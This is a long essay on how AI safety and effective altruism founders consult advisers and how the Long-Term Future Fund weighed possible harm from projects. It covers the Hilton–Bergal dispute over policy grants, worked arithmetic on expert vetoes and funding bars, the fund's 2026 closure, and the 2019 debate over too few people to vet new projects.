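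Several people liked the idea, including Jan Kulveit, who was working on a similar platform and offered to talk. He thought the project could do a lot of good but might also do a lot of harm by "taking up the space" and making it difficult to create a better version. He advised Wong not to launch even a minimal version without consulting extensively. Another commenter told Wong to get support from community leaders and institutions by holding meetings and giving some of their people advisory roles. Wong replied that he had been talking with many people and would continue.

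By March 2019 Wong had paused the project. In a comment on *EA is vetting-constrained*, a forum post about the shortage of people to assess new projects, he wrote that much of the feedback on the prototype had been positive, but that "one EA" had tried to block the launch unilaterally. Wong said this person wanted a central organization behind the platform, such as the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's conferences, instead of a newer team like his. He disagreed because no major organization seemed substantially interested in building such a platform soon, and one could still take a key role later. He said he paused work because he didn't want to upset the person.

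This is only Wong's account, and he didn't name the person, who may have had reasons that Wong left out or didn't know about. If his account is complete, 80,000 Hours' procedure would not have required him to stop, since one person is not a significant minority of the many he had consulted, and preferring a different organizer is not the same as expecting significant harm. The objector also had no formal power over the project; Wong just wanted to stay on good terms with someone in a small community.

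Kulveit's public concern is harder to classify. A mediocre platform for everybody's projects could do harm if people settled on it and nobody built a better one, whereas a mediocre newsletter does little harm because anyone can start another. 80,000 Hours counts this kind of crowding out as harm. So critics of a shared service can move from "this isn't good enough" to "this would be harmful" with very little extra argument, and the distinction gives the founder less protection.

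### Advice and permission

In March 2019 Kulveit published his own plan for a platform to evaluate project ideas, in *Request for comments*. He too had consulted people first. He thanked nine by name and had shared the draft with Wong and with people working on two grant programs. Ryan Carey, one of the nine, still suggested that he should have sought Wong's feedback, and Kulveit replied that he already had. Oliver Habryka of the LTFF thought the design could do more harm than good by wasting busy experts' time.

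Kulveit said consultation had mainly taught him how differently people estimated the numbers of good and bad projects. He doubted that he and his critics could reach a consensus, but wrote that this shouldn't stop them from trying to move forward. The step of seeking agreement can evidently fail even when well-informed people argue at length.

In the same discussion, Wong asked whether Kulveit wanted every project leader to seek approval from a central committee before publicizing a project. Wong feared that early negative feedback would end projects that might have gone well, and that people would be afraid to support anything the evaluators had not backed. Kulveit had already written that his evaluations would not be an official "seal of approval". That fairly answers the concern about formal approval, but Wong's own pause shows that an opinion can have the same effect as a refusal even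 when no rule requires approval.

They also disagreed about how much harm projects might do. Wong had watched the movement's projects for five years and had not seen many that were clearly harmful. Kulveit replied that this could be true and still leave out the largest part of the expected value, because one long-term project with a large, non-obvious downside might outweigh all the others. Startup investors can mostly ignore this problem because an ordinary startup can't do much worse than lose their money. Kulveit's argument justifies careful consultation on projects that could affect human extinction or a whole field's reputation, but not on every volunteer's website.

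An adviser's other roles can make the advice hard to weigh. Kulveit had a rival design, so he had a reason to prefer that Wong wait, but he was also one of the few people who had thought hard about the problem. He disclosed the rival design, which is about all anyone in a small field can do. Kulveit also thought people gave funders' opinions too much weight and might take them as a reason to stop trying. A commenter replied that friends are too nice, and that willingness to fund a project is a much stronger signal than friendly notes on a draft.

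### Founders who took advice

Toon Alfrink, who wrote *EA is vetting-constrained*, later described an experience that supports this commenter. Near the end of RAISE, an AI safety education project he ran, he talked with its funder for about an hour a month about whether to continue. When the funder lost confidence and withdrew, Alfrink finally had the information he needed to decide to quit, and he said he didn't know how much longer he would otherwise have gone on. He was grateful for the conversations and proposed that grantmakers work this way in general. But the funder had stopped thinking the project was a good investment, which is a judgment about waste, not harm. Alfrink's case is evidence that frank advice can free a founder to do something else, but it isn't evidence of how well advisers detect harm.

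The clearest benefit in founders' accounts is avoiding duplicate work. In a reply to *Requesting community input on the upcoming EA Projects Platform*, someone from the EA Hub, a website for the movement's members and groups, said they had halted a project called Research Initiatives after learning that the LessWrong forum's developers were already working on something similar. Wong said someone had just pitched him an idea without knowing that it had already been a project with volunteers, including Wong. In such cases, a single conversation with the right person can save months, and the founder can act on it without a vote or three objections.

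Feedback from strangers can be rougher. One forum user proposed a list of donors, and the post's score fell below zero. In the discussion under *Request for comments*, Kulveit complained that people had voted the post down without much discussion of its problems. Habryka thought the comments had explained the problems well enough. He thought the user would have had a kinder reception if he had posted two or three paragraphs instead of a finished plan, and that people would then have told him about the long history of failed attempts to coordinate donors. Starting with a short description is good advice for any founder, because objections are easier to hear before months of work, and advisers are less likely to fear that the founder is about to rush ahead.

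Consultation can also protect sensitive information. Kulveit's plan included a roughly 15-minute check for such information before anyone posted a proposal publicly. In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Hobbhahn suggested that safety groups ask trusted outsiders whether their research might also make AI systems more capable, and then choose carefully what to publish and who should see it. But consulting people also spreads the information, so a founder with a dangerous plan should first ask one trusted expert, who can help decide who else may see it.

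### Whom founders can ask now

Kulveit wrote in 2019 that people at the core of the movement could send a document to a few relevant colleagues, while people outside the core struggled to get honest and informative feedback. Ryan Kidd of the training program MATS described the same advantage in *AI safety undervalues founders*. He thinks he would have found it hard to make the connections MATS needed to grow if he hadn't attended a workshop in the winter of 2021–22. He notes that some potential founders still lack access to the shared offices where grantmakers and other influential people spend time.

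Guides published since 2025 try to make up for this. In *14+ AI Safety Advisors You Can Speak to* (2025), Bryce announced a public list of people and organizations that offer advice calls to newcomers, and said a call with 80,000 Hours did much to lead him to his own job. The list is on AISafety.com. *Resources for starting and growing an AI safety org* announced the toolkit for founders that the site added in April 2026. *Career Advice for People Thinking about Starting an AI Safety Organization* offers free calls of 30 to 60 minutes with an experienced charity entrepreneur, open to first-time founders. Kidd tells founders to write a one-page pitch, share it on Slack, on forums and with friends, and ask the AI Safety Founders Network for feedback.

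A founder can learn from a half-hour call with a stranger that a project already exists or that the budget is unrealistic. The founder is less likely to learn that a particular ministry is tired of AI safety groups, because an adviser may know this only in confidence and hesitate to tell someone new. A more basic difference from 80,000 Hours' procedure is that Kidd tells founders to get feedback on the idea but doesn't say when they should give it up.

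Luc Brinkman and a co-author who writes as plex are more worried about harm in *Two Skillsets You Need to Launch an Impactful AI Safety Project* (2026), the first post of a guide for founders. They urge readers to act, but warn that doing so can be a really bad idea because of the unilateralist's curse, which they leave to the last post in the series. They think very good and very bad AI safety projects can look very similar at the start. Founders may misjudge which kind they have, because someone who can't bear the thought of contributing to a catastrophe may decide the work is good without honestly checking. Brinkman and plex recommend imagining the bad outcome and coming to terms with it before asking how likely it is. An outside adviser, who hasn't staked a career on the project, can ask that question more easily.

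## How the Long-Term Future Fund screens projects for possible harm

Founders can ignore everyone they ask for advice, but to get $50,000 from the LTFF they have to persuade its managers, and sometimes also a stranger the managers consult.

In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Asya Bergal recalls that the fund had five volunteer managers when she joined in June 2020. They held three grant rounds a year, considering around 50 applications and giving away about $450,000 in each. In *Long Term Future Fund*, a public question session that December, they explained how they chose grants.

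### From application to vote

Managers first discarded applications that had little to do with the long-term future, such as a request to support a local recycling charity. The chair assigned a primary evaluator to each remaining application. Bergal took over assigning evaluators in February 2021. The evaluator looked at the applicant's earlier work, consulted references and sometimes interviewed the applicant. For borderline policy projects, Bergal also asked people who worked in policy for their opinions.

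The managers then scored the project from −5 to +5, where zero meant no impact. A project needed an average of at least 2.5 to get a grant. Suppose five managers give a training course 5, 5, 2, 1 and 0. The average is 2.6, so the course gets a grant even though three of the five managers scored it below 2.5.

Averaging also gives extra weight to a manager who expects harm. Suppose four managers give a plan to brief legislators 4, 4, 3 and 3. The plan passes with an average of 2.8 if the fifth thinks it useless and gives it 0, but fails with an average of 2.4 if the fifth thinks it mildly harmful and gives it −2. One manager can't always block a project, though. If the other four all give it 5, even a −5 leaves the average at 3.

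By 2022 the managers had a looser rule. Someone from the fund said in the discussion under *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund* that managers generally funded a project if at least one of them was excited about it, and needed a very good reason to veto a grant that a colleague was championing.

Adam Gleave, then a fund manager, said in 2020 that the managers were deliberately cautious about projects that might do significant harm, to avoid the unilateralist's curse. He estimated that this caution affected less than 10% of their decisions overall, but a larger share in policy, biosecurity and community building. He also said he expected a project to do little good unless he saw a clear case for it, because most projects won't affect the long-term future.

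Bergal gave similar reasons for her rejections. Apart from the obvious misfits, most of the projects she turned down didn't seem valuable enough even if they went well. A smaller number came from people who hadn't shown they could carry out their plans. The managers accepted roughly 15% to 30% of applications that weren't obvious rejections, so they turned down most serious applicants, and harm probably had little to do with most of those rejections.

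When someone asked in the same session which projects could do harm, Bergal's examples included speeding up a risky technology without speeding up safety work even more. She also worried about projects that would make a second attempt harder. For example, if a big effort to teach high school students about effective altruism went badly, the next group to try would have trouble winning over parents. She added that she didn't think most projects would be harmful.

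### Sam Hilton's complaint

In August 2022 Hilton wrote that the LTFF seemed to almost never fund new projects that tried to influence public policy, although its staff had encouraged policy people to apply. He knew of an applicant at an established think tank, three groups that wanted to start something like a think tank, and a group planning a mass campaign. The fund had turned down all five, though they looked competent to him, and one later got money from FTX.

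Hilton was more troubled by the reasons applicants reported, which included downside risks that nobody could specify, anonymous vetoes, and a worry that a successful project might be hard to shut down if the managers came to dislike it. He admitted that his evidence was circumstantial and that all the projects he had in mind might have been harmful. He also praised the managers for publishing their grants and giving feedback at all, since he could not have written the post otherwise.

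Bergal's reply confirmed much of this. She set a higher bar for organizations than for other projects because an organization is more likely to carry on after the fund decides it isn't worth supporting. This is a more polite version of the worry about shutting projects down. Open Philanthropy had its own bar for new organizations. Bergal also set a much higher bar for projects that dealt with policymakers than for policy research. The managers regularly paid for research, including doctoral work on AI governance, but she could think of only three grants in the previous year for projects that dealt with policymakers, two of them to new projects.

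Hilton was therefore roughly right about how rare these grants were, though he was wrong in half suspecting that there were none. Neither of them said how many such projects had applied, so readers can't calculate an acceptance rate from the exchange.

They disagreed about who should run such projects. Hilton had gathered that funders felt safest with very senior people they already knew, perhaps with 20 years' experience. Bergal said that 20 years was too high a bar, but that she was much more likely to fund senior applicants. People in policy had told Hilton that seniority could increase the risk, because senior people often bring political baggage while junior ones can work without attracting attention. Both views could be right about different projects, since a retired minister will probably make fewer mistakes in a meeting than a recent graduate but will also draw more attention to it.

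### Four ways a policy project could do harm

Bergal listed four risks of working with policymakers. A project could push a harmful policy, make an issue partisan, give officials a bad impression of people who care about the long-term future, or take the place of a better project. Ian David Moss, who had dealt with several of the movement's funders, responded to each risk in the comments on Hilton's post. He thought funders overestimated the danger, especially with new projects.

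Moss argued that a harmful policy is unlikely to become law unless many different groups accept it, because lobbyists, officials, journalists and think tanks all fight over any policy that matters. Bergal agreed that the risk was very low for most grants. She noted that it is higher among applicants who are unusually good at getting things done, so choosing competent applicants won't remove it.

Moss thought election campaigns were much more likely than ordinary policy work to make an issue partisan. His example was Carrick Flynn, who had just run for Congress as a Democrat on effective altruist themes, with the support of two of the party's largest donors. Moss said the campaign hardly politicized longtermism. Bergal agreed that the risk of politicization was very low for most grants. But Flynn's campaign is only one case, and it ended in the primary, before any Republican had much reason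 to attack him.

They did disagree about bad impressions. Moss said that someone who is off-putting or incompetent won't get far in policy and so won't do much damage. Bergal replied that such people often get an official's attention, and that the official forms an impression of them whether or not their proposal succeeds. Bergal has the better argument, since a founder can make a bad impression in one meeting.

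Moss also doubted that one small group could do much to crowd out others, because policymakers deal with a huge number of organizations and there are many ways to reach them. Bergal was concerned that other longtermists might assume the existing group had the area covered or feel awkward about working separately from it. She said she had seen this happen to other projects in the movement. Crowding out does harm only if the existing group is worse than the one it keeps out, which Bergal had called fairly rare in 2020, though more likely in policy and movement building.

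### The risks of not acting

Moss complained more broadly that funders look for possible harm without estimating its size and comparing it with the benefits. In his experience, at least three of the movement's funders judged risk by general impression, and "the risks of not acting are almost never assessed". For example, if a longtermist group doesn't try to meet a policymaker tomorrow, someone with much worse ideas may get the meeting instead.

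Hilton had made a similar point with different examples. A grant can reduce a project's risk by paying for a good communications person. A new project can make other people's work safer, and he mentioned one that helped longtermist academics deal with policymakers. Refusing a grant can also mean missing a rare opportunity to change policy, like the one COVID-19 created.

Bergal disagreed mainly about the benefits. Many of the rejected projects were for work on AI policy, and she didn't think longtermists had very good concrete requests to make of policymakers in that area. She would have liked to estimate the risks of every application numerically, but the managers had limited time and she preferred to spend it on projects with unusually large potential benefits. Moss accepted that full estimates were too much to ask of this fund, but he didn't want managers to replace them with extreme caution.

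The risk of not acting is part of the benefit side of the same estimate. Suppose an official will meet only one outside group about AI this year, and a lobbyist who opposes all safety rules will get the meeting if the longtermists don't. The value of a grant to the longtermists then includes keeping the lobbyist out, even if their own proposals are modest. A manager who assumes nobody else would take the meeting will score the grant too low. But if the official would meet both groups anyway, the grant doesn't have this benefit. Moss gave no evidence of how often a longtermist group displaces a worse one, and he said he knew the LTFF less well than some other funders.

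About a month later, Hilton wrote that he and Bergal had mostly talked past each other, because he had been asking about risk while she had been answering about benefits. In reply to her point, he said that in two years of policy work he had always had low-risk AI policies to ask for, such as caution in military uses, and he pointed her to a database of more than 250 policy proposals on existential risk. He also said that none of the rejected applications he knew of had been about AI.

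### Oliver Habryka's doubts about policy work

Habryka said he was probably the fund manager most skeptical of policy work, mostly because he doubted it would achieve anything. He had seen plans to get clever people into government fail a good number of times, and many people in policy had told him they found it hard to think clearly inside government institutions. He didn't think anyone had yet achieved a real policy success relevant to the long-term future.

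He also thought that seeking power by placing allies in government was uncooperative and bad for the movement's own thinking. He thought a weak policy project was more likely to do harm than weak research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

Hilton described meeting this skepticism in an interview, where he faced an hour of questions about whether any policy work was worth doing. Habryka said that he had conducted the interview and that Hilton's description was a strawman of his questions. He said he had wanted to know how Hilton would overcome obstacles that people in policy often report, and that he asked alignment researchers equally basic questions about their work. Hilton apologized and edited his post.

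Bergal said that only Habryka questioned people this way and that he had been the primary evaluator for very few, if any, of the policy applications. She had arranged the interview because she expected Hilton, who knew the movement well, to be open to a frank discussion. Hilton's interview was therefore poor evidence of how the fund usually treated policy applicants. Habryka still had a vote, but under the fund's usual rule a skeptical manager couldn't easily stop a grant that a colleague wanted to make.

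Hilton offered one success, the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations in the British Parliament. As far as he knew, it had received the fund's only public grant for policy advocacy. He credited it with about one policy change for every nine months and £35,000 spent, but warned readers that he was biased. A count of policy changes also doesn't measure how much they reduced the risk of a catastrophe. Hilton agreed with Habryka that the effect on existential risk was probably small, at least for a while.

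### What several vetoes do to the bar

Hilton also worried that managers who know little about policy might ask several outside experts about a risky grant, then drop it if any of them objected. If the experts had very different views, at least one might object to almost every policy project, and the fund's real bar would be higher than any single expert's. He had heard this scenario from someone else in policy and said he had no idea whether the fund worked like this.

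The arithmetic supports him. With the same invented error rates as for the ten advisers above, one expert with a veto would wrongly stop 20% of sound projects and rightly stop 60% of harmful ones. If two independent experts each have a veto, a sound project gets past both with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, so they stop 36% of sound projects. A harmful project gets past both with a probability of 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, so they stop 84% of harmful ones.

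The last column of the table assumes that 10 of every 100 projects are harmful. It shows how many additional sound projects are stopped for each additional harmful project stopped when the last expert is added.

| Experts with a veto | Sound projects stopped | Harmful projects stopped | Sound projects lost per harmful one, for the last expert added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% | 3 |
| 2 | 36% | 84% | 6 |
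| 3 | 49% | 94% | 12 |
| 5 | 67% | 99% | 48 |

Each additional expert rejects twice as many sound projects for every harmful one stopped as the expert before, because each approves 80% of the sound projects they see but only 40% of the harmful ones. A second expert is worth having if the average harmful project would do more than six times as much harm as the average sound one does good. For a fifth expert, the harm would have to be more than 48 times as great as the good.

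Someone from the fund replied that they would be surprised if this had a large effect, because the managers rarely asked more than one or two experts. If so, only the top two rows of the table apply, and the fund is far from Hilton's worst case, in which almost every policy grant fails. But even a second veto nearly doubles the share of sound projects that the fund loses. The same person conceded that in policy and biological risk, the managers probably don't fund a project if the expert they ask tends to be negative. The managers also seemed to ask more experts about policy grants than about others. So Hilton's mechanism probably has a mild effect in these fields.

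The table also assumes that the experts judge independently. This may be roughly true in policy, where Bergal had found a surprising amount of disagreement about which projects were good. A second veto therefore probably does make it harder for a project to pass.

That disagreement is a problem even when the managers ask only one expert. Suppose half of the available experts object to 5% of sound projects and the other half to 35%. The average is still 20%, but an applicant with a sound project is seven times as likely to face an objection from one of the harsher experts as from one of the others. Bergal acknowledged that the choice of advisers made a big difference.

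The fund had good reason to use outside experts, because funding any project that one manager champions exposes the fund to the unilateralist's curse. If each of five managers independently has a 10% chance of championing a harmful project, there is a 41% chance that at least one will. If each has a 30% chance of championing a sound project, the chance that at least one will is 83%. An expert with the error rates above would cut the harmful project's chance of funding from 41% to 16%, and the sound project's from 83% to 67%. A second expert would cut these chances to 7% and 53%. On these numbers, one expert seems a sensible check on an enthusiastic manager, but a second makes sense only where the possible harm is large.

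Some commenters thought the fund should instead hire more managers who understood policy. One pointed out that all four managers listed on its website had computer science degrees and none had policy experience. The list was out of date, as Rebecca Kagan, who had worked in federal agencies, think tanks and campaigns, had already joined. Linch Zhang, another manager, doubted that people from a field always judge its grants more favorably. He had more of a background in forecasting than his colleagues but didn't think he was more optimistic about forecasting grants.

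### References that applicants can't see

Managers had sometimes turned down projects, in policy and other areas, because of private information. Bergal said they withheld this information to protect its source. Hilton wanted the fund to be open by default about its expert advisers. Another commenter suggested that the managers at least ask the experts whether they would mind being named.

Bergal's argument is strong when the private information concerns the applicant's conduct. A junior employee may well not report that a founder bullied the staff if the founder will find out. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Linch, calebp and colleagues, 2023), Zhang wrote that he was rather hesitant to recommend money for organizations whose leaders he considered unusually likely to be "interpersonally dangerous". Managers can hardly judge this risk without confidential reports.

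Secrecy is harder to defend when an expert simply thinks the plan is bad. A manager could pass on the objection without naming the expert, for instance by telling the applicant that a particular committee has already heard from three similar groups. The applicant could then change the plan or show that the expert was mistaken. In some small fields the objection alone would identify the expert, but that won't be true of every objection.

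A vague refusal also conflicts with advice from the 2020 question session, because applicants can't do much to limit a risk that nobody will describe. After Bergal gave her examples of harmful projects, another respondent encouraged people who think carefully about risks and listen to criticism to try risky projects anyway. This respondent believed that applicants wouldn't be rejected for taking calculated risks, but would be if they did nothing to limit them.

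### What the fund has paid for since

The fund had grown much larger by the time of this dispute. Linch and colleagues reported that it made about 250 grants in 2022, totaling around $10 million, and Habryka estimated its staff at the equivalent of one and a half full-time people. That is 11 or 12 hours of work per grant, including time spent on rejected applications. Applicants were already waiting a month or two for answers. Bergal's remark that the managers didn't have time for a numerical risk analysis of each project is easy to believe.

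The fund's public list of grants understates what its managers have done for policy work, and outsiders can't check by how much. Habryka said in 2022 that nearly all policy applicants asked the fund not to publish a description of their grant, and that the managers often referred the good ones to private funders instead. When a reader asked in another forum exchange why a list of grants included so little policy work, someone from the fund answered that few people had applied for it and that many of those who did would be better off at an existing organization. The association with effective altruism also made it difficult to publicize such grants.

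The fund's published borderline decisions, which disguise real applications, give a little more evidence of how it screens projects. One list has nine entries, for amounts from $6,000 for weekend work on interpreting language models to $175,000 for three years of doctoral research. Several involve work close to policy. One applicant wants $25,000 to finish a book on international law and AI while advising international bodies, another wants $105,000 to develop screening standards for companies that make DNA, and a third wants $40,000 to study how coalitions form in AI governance.

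These entries suggest that by then a project could involve contact with officials and still be close to the funding bar. The first two applicants also had long records in their fields, which fits Bergal's preference for experience. But the list doesn't separate accepted projects from rejected ones, as a reader complained, and none of the descriptions mentions a possible harm. Donors can use the list to judge what a little more money would fund, but applicants can learn almost nothing from it about what the managers consider too dangerous.

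### The fund's closure

The LTFF's managers announced on August 11, 2026 that the fund was closing. EA Funds had earlier planned to hire new full-time leaders for it and probably rename it, according to *A brief update on EA Funds, and a recruitment announcement*. By then the fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, or an average of about $43,000 each.

Caleb Parikh, who led the fund at the end, gave his reasons for closing it in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026). Many other funders now support AI safety, and he and his colleagues thought their other work was more valuable. Their relationship with the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that houses EA Funds, also caused difficulties. Some of the grants that most excited Parikh created legal risks for the charity, or reputational risks for it and the movement. These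 included grants to individuals and companies, and grants for work close to policy and nonpartisan advocacy. Over time he found himself changing what he was willing to consider to suit the charity's operations.

This is a different kind of risk from the ones Bergal listed in 2022. A grant can create legal problems for the charity that pays it without being likely to harm anyone else, and a founder refused for this reason may wrongly conclude that the project is dangerous. Parikh thought the charity's caution was reasonable, but he didn't want to keep working within it.

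The managers are dividing the remaining money. About $2.8 million will go to existing applicants and other longtermist projects, largely through Lightcone Commons, a new funding platform that Habryka started. The other roughly $0.9 million will help start the Transformative AI Fund, a successor within EA Funds with a new full-time team.

Its head, Lowe Lundin, set out his plans in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026). It will mainly support new projects in technical AI safety and AI governance, usually with less than $150,000, and he wants it to be "tolerant of failure". A project can fail without hurting anyone, so a founder can't infer from this how the new team will treat a plan that might do harm. Lundin gives no rule for outside experts and doesn't say whether work with policymakers will be held to a stricter standard. He promises quarterly reports that explain a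 sample of the grants and include confidential ones in the totals. According to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, EA Funds has also agreed to an outside evaluation of the new fund, expected in early 2027.

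## The 2019 debate over too few people to assess projects

By 2022, when Bergal said that the LTFF's managers had limited time, effective altruists had been arguing for years about whether their funders had enough people to assess applications. The argument grew out of an older one about whether the movement was short of money or talent.

### Money or talent

An organization is short of money if it has found good people but can't pay them, and short of talent if it can pay but can't find anyone suitable. In annual surveys by 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism from 2017 to 2019, the movement's organizations reported a shortage of talent.

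Many readers took this to mean that the organizations would want them. *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, a forum post by someone who had been through 20 application processes, describes how hard the repeated rejections were. The writer felt the movement was telling people that work on the long-term future mattered most but didn't need their donations either, though they admitted that nobody was literally saying so. There was plenty of money and there were plenty of willing people, but the money wasn't reaching them.

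Toon Alfrink, who ran the education project RAISE, offered an explanation on March 9, 2019, in *EA is vetting-constrained*. He first published the post under the byline "EA person". When a commenter asked why, he said he hadn't wanted to endanger the projects he was involved in by criticizing people who might fund them. He didn't expect a bad reaction, but he would have been taking the risk on other people's behalf. He gave his name after readers liked it.

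### Alfrink's two explanations

Alfrink began by pointing out that the movement had billions of dollars and that talented people couldn't get jobs in it. He estimated that at least 10 to 20 budding organizations would love to use the money to hire those people, and he knew at least five of the founders personally. He based the estimate on his own impression and asked readers to prove him wrong.

He saw this as a delegation problem. Anyone who hands over a task needs a way to tell whether the other person can do it. A company can review its employees' work, and a market rewards whatever sells, but a grantmaker has to judge a new organization before it has done much.

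He saw two possible reasons why so few new organizations got money. Grantmakers might have high standards and believe that the newcomers fell short and would do damage, perhaps to the movement's prestige. Or they might be so understaffed that they couldn't tell whether an organization met their standards, in which case the safest choice would be to hold off or fund an established group instead. He suspected both were true.

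Alfrink's evidence included two startups. One reached the interview stage with a grantmaker, which then rejected it. When the founders pressed for feedback, the grantmaker said it lacked the expertise to evaluate projects on existential risk and so relied more on references. The other startup approached at least four grantmakers, and three of them deferred to the fourth. The fourth promised a decision in November, then in December, then after the holidays, and still hadn't given one when Alfrink wrote. At one point it told the founders it didn't have the capacity to review their application properly.

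Both stories fit the staffing explanation well, but they come from applicants, who may have been told "We don't have the capacity" as a polite way of turning down a project that looked weak.

Alfrink also thought EA Funds mostly made safe bets that needed little vetting. He cited an August 2018 payout whose manager had suggested that established groups might spend the money on child care and better electronics. A commenter replied that the two payouts since then had included less established projects. Another thought the earlier choices might have reflected the limited time of a single manager, Nick Beckstead. If so, the later payouts support Alfrink's case, because the fund backed less established projects once more people were available to assess applications.

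He said he would be very surprised if every established organization did more good with an extra dollar than every new one. That is hard to dispute, but a grantmaker can accept it and still be cautious about funding new organizations because she can't tell which of them are better.

### Replies from people who gave out money

Denise Melchin managed grants at the EA Meta Fund, which supported projects to build the movement. She had just run the fund's first open application round. In earlier rounds, every grantee had come through personal networks. She got far fewer applications than she expected and would have had time to vet more. The fund paid for about a quarter of them. About half seemed clearly below the bar, so she didn't investigate them further. The remaining quarter were borderline, and looking into them usually didn't change her initial view. A year later she said that all of this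 was still true, and that the fund received about 12 applications per round.

At that rate, each round would bring roughly three grants, six quick refusals and three borderline cases. If Melchin was right about the six she didn't investigate, another assessor would have changed very little. She thought her field needed more mentoring and more people to seek out projects, though she said other fields were different.

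Claire Zabel, who made grants at Open Philanthropy, thought Alfrink was roughly right but that "vetting" wasn't quite the right word. She said funders had already made the easy grants, and each further one took more effort. Sometimes the case for a project was confusing, or the staff didn't know the people involved. Sometimes an inexperienced team needed advice, or was working on something slightly different from what the funder wanted, and the two sides had to talk until one of them changed its mind. Often someone had a vague idea and needed help with all of it. She wanted more experienced grantmakers and mentors.

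Zabel also suspected that lowering the bar would be bad for the world. She said she couldn't easily explain why and wasn't sure she wanted to. Applicants might reasonably find that frustrating, since it was the main point they could have argued with her about.

Jan Kulveit, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought the scarcest resource was the time of senior people with expertise and good judgment. A grantmaker who receives a proposal for an ambitious startup involving AI alignment often doesn't know the subject and has to ask someone who does. Junior experts hesitate to endorse such an ambitious project, and the few people whose opinion would be decisive are busy. Hiring more grantmakers would therefore help less than one might expect.

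One commenter doubted that senior experts were needed. Venture capitalists are seldom leading experts on the industries they invest in, and like many of the movement's funders, they rely heavily on the strength of the founding team. Most of the projects this commenter had seen weren't technically deep.

Generalists seem better at judging whether a project will succeed than whether it will do harm. A generalist can usually tell that two founders are capable and get on well, but is much less likely to spot a danger that only specialists know about. Kulveit's experts therefore matter most for the projects with the most downside risk, which are a minority of those funders see.

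Established organizations weren't getting much scrutiny either. A commenter noted that Open Philanthropy had recently changed how it funded movement-building groups, partly because it was giving them less oversight and vetting than it wanted to. It also worried that individual donors overestimated how deeply it had investigated. A grant to a well-known group may therefore look safe only because nobody has examined the group's risks.

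Several people proposed ways to train more assessors. In one scheme, a hundred donors would each put $10,000 into one of ten lotteries, and the ten winners would each have $100,000 to give away. That is enough to fund a small new organization for a year, and each winner would get practice at choosing one. The proposer became less enthusiastic after reading Kulveit's comment, since ten new amateurs wouldn't add to the supply of senior experts.

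Brendon Wong, who had paused his project platform, wanted funders to share applications so that founders would not have to apply to each one separately. He had heard the objection that a funder might not want others to fund projects it had rejected. He answered that successful venture capital firms regularly pass on companies that are later worth billions. His answer applies to projects that a funder rejected because it thought they would fail. A funder that expected a project to cause harm could still share the application along with its reasons.

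### The same queue under different bars

Another commenter thought Alfrink's two explanations couldn't be separated, because the amount of vetting needed depends on funders' standards. It could range from none, if standards are low enough, to more than anyone could provide. When funders can't check everyone, either their standards are right and they need more staff, or their standards are too high. The commenter leaned toward the standards being too high, and thought worrying about the movement's reputation made it harder to innovate.

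Suppose a funder has 40 applications that look alike at first reading. Half of the projects would do 8 units of good and half would do 2, so an unchecked project would do 5 units on average. Checking a project takes 20 hours and reveals which kind it is. The staff have 200 hours, enough to check ten projects, but checking all 40 would take 800. The bar is the minimum amount of good that a grant must be expected to do.

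| Bar | Unchecked applications | What a check can do | What the funder seems to lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fund | Nothing | Nothing, if it has the money |
| 4 | Fund | Catch a weak project | Some time for checking |
| 6 | Refuse | Rescue a good project | Staff |
| 9 | Refuse | Nothing | Good projects |

The 40 applications are the same in every row. At a bar of 6, the staff check ten and fund about five. The other 30 get nothing, although about 15 of them would have passed. Those founders will rightly complain of understaffing. At a bar of 1, the funder can pay for all 40 without checking any. At a bar of 9, it refuses all 40 and says that there aren't enough good projects.

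The bar should depend on what the money could otherwise do, not on how generous the funder feels. *The EA movement has a lot of money*, another forum post, compares the bar to the minimum return that a firm demands from an investment. A firm shouldn't put money into a project that returns 9% if its shareholders could get 10% from the stock market. Similarly, a bar of 6 makes sense if the money would do 6 units of good somewhere else, but much less sense if it would otherwise sit in an account for years.

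Now suppose the weaker half of the projects would each do 2 units of harm instead of 2 units of good. An unchecked application would still be worth 3 on average, above a bar of 1. But a funder that pays for all 40 will pay for 20 harmful projects, any of which a check could have stopped. If each of those projects would do 10 units of harm, the average falls to −1, and even a funder with very low standards should refuse unchecked applications. A funder with low standards can therefore skip vetting only when the projects are fairly harmless.

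Funders also differ in how sure they want to be. At a bar of 4, the funder in the table pays for unchecked projects because they clear the bar on average. A more cautious funder might insist on knowing that each project clears it, and would need 800 hours of checking too. People who say a funder's standards are too high may mean that it expects projects to do too much good, or that it wants too much certainty, which is what uses up staff time.

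### Risks to the founder

By July 2020, *Collection of constraints in EA* (Agarwalla, 2020) could list posts blaming a shortage of vetting, networks, coordination, particular skills or willingness to take risks. The post about risk was Edo Arad's *EA is risk-constrained* (2020).

Arad meant the risks people take with their own careers, savings and reputations, which are separate from downside risk. Someone who leaves a good job to start an AI safety group may end up with no income and two years of work on their résumé that no other employer understands. Each person is sensible to avoid this, but the movement then gets fewer new projects. Arad suggested better norms around failure, insurance or pension funds for people who take risky jobs, and more effort on vetting, which he saw as a way to bring people into a circle of trust.

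One commenter didn't want to insure middle-class people in rich countries and thought they should save some money before taking a risk. Another replied that a well-run but risky project might have a one in ten chance of working and take six months to test. A founder who kept trying such projects would take five years on average to succeed, which is a long time to cover with savings.

A commenter then returned to vetting, arguing that if no organization or individual will support your project, nobody else is convinced of its impact, and you should probably do something else. That is good advice if funders have assessed the project and said no. But the founders in Alfrink's second story had learned only that three funders deferred to a fourth, which was busy. They would have been wrong to give up for that reason, although they may have had to anyway for lack of money.

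### Alfrink's second look

Alfrink revisited his post in 2021 and thought it was even more relevant, because he had seen a surge of new initiatives at the movement's London conference and there was more unspent money.

He had also applied to the EA Meta Fund with what he called a slightly wacky project, which he gave a 20% chance of success. The fund turned it down without explanation, and he calculated that the email contained about 0.3 bits of information. This is correct for a refusal he thought 80% likely (−log₂ 0.8 ≈ 0.32). He learned almost nothing from it about what the fund wanted. He thought people close to grantmakers might get money so often because they could find this out in conversation.

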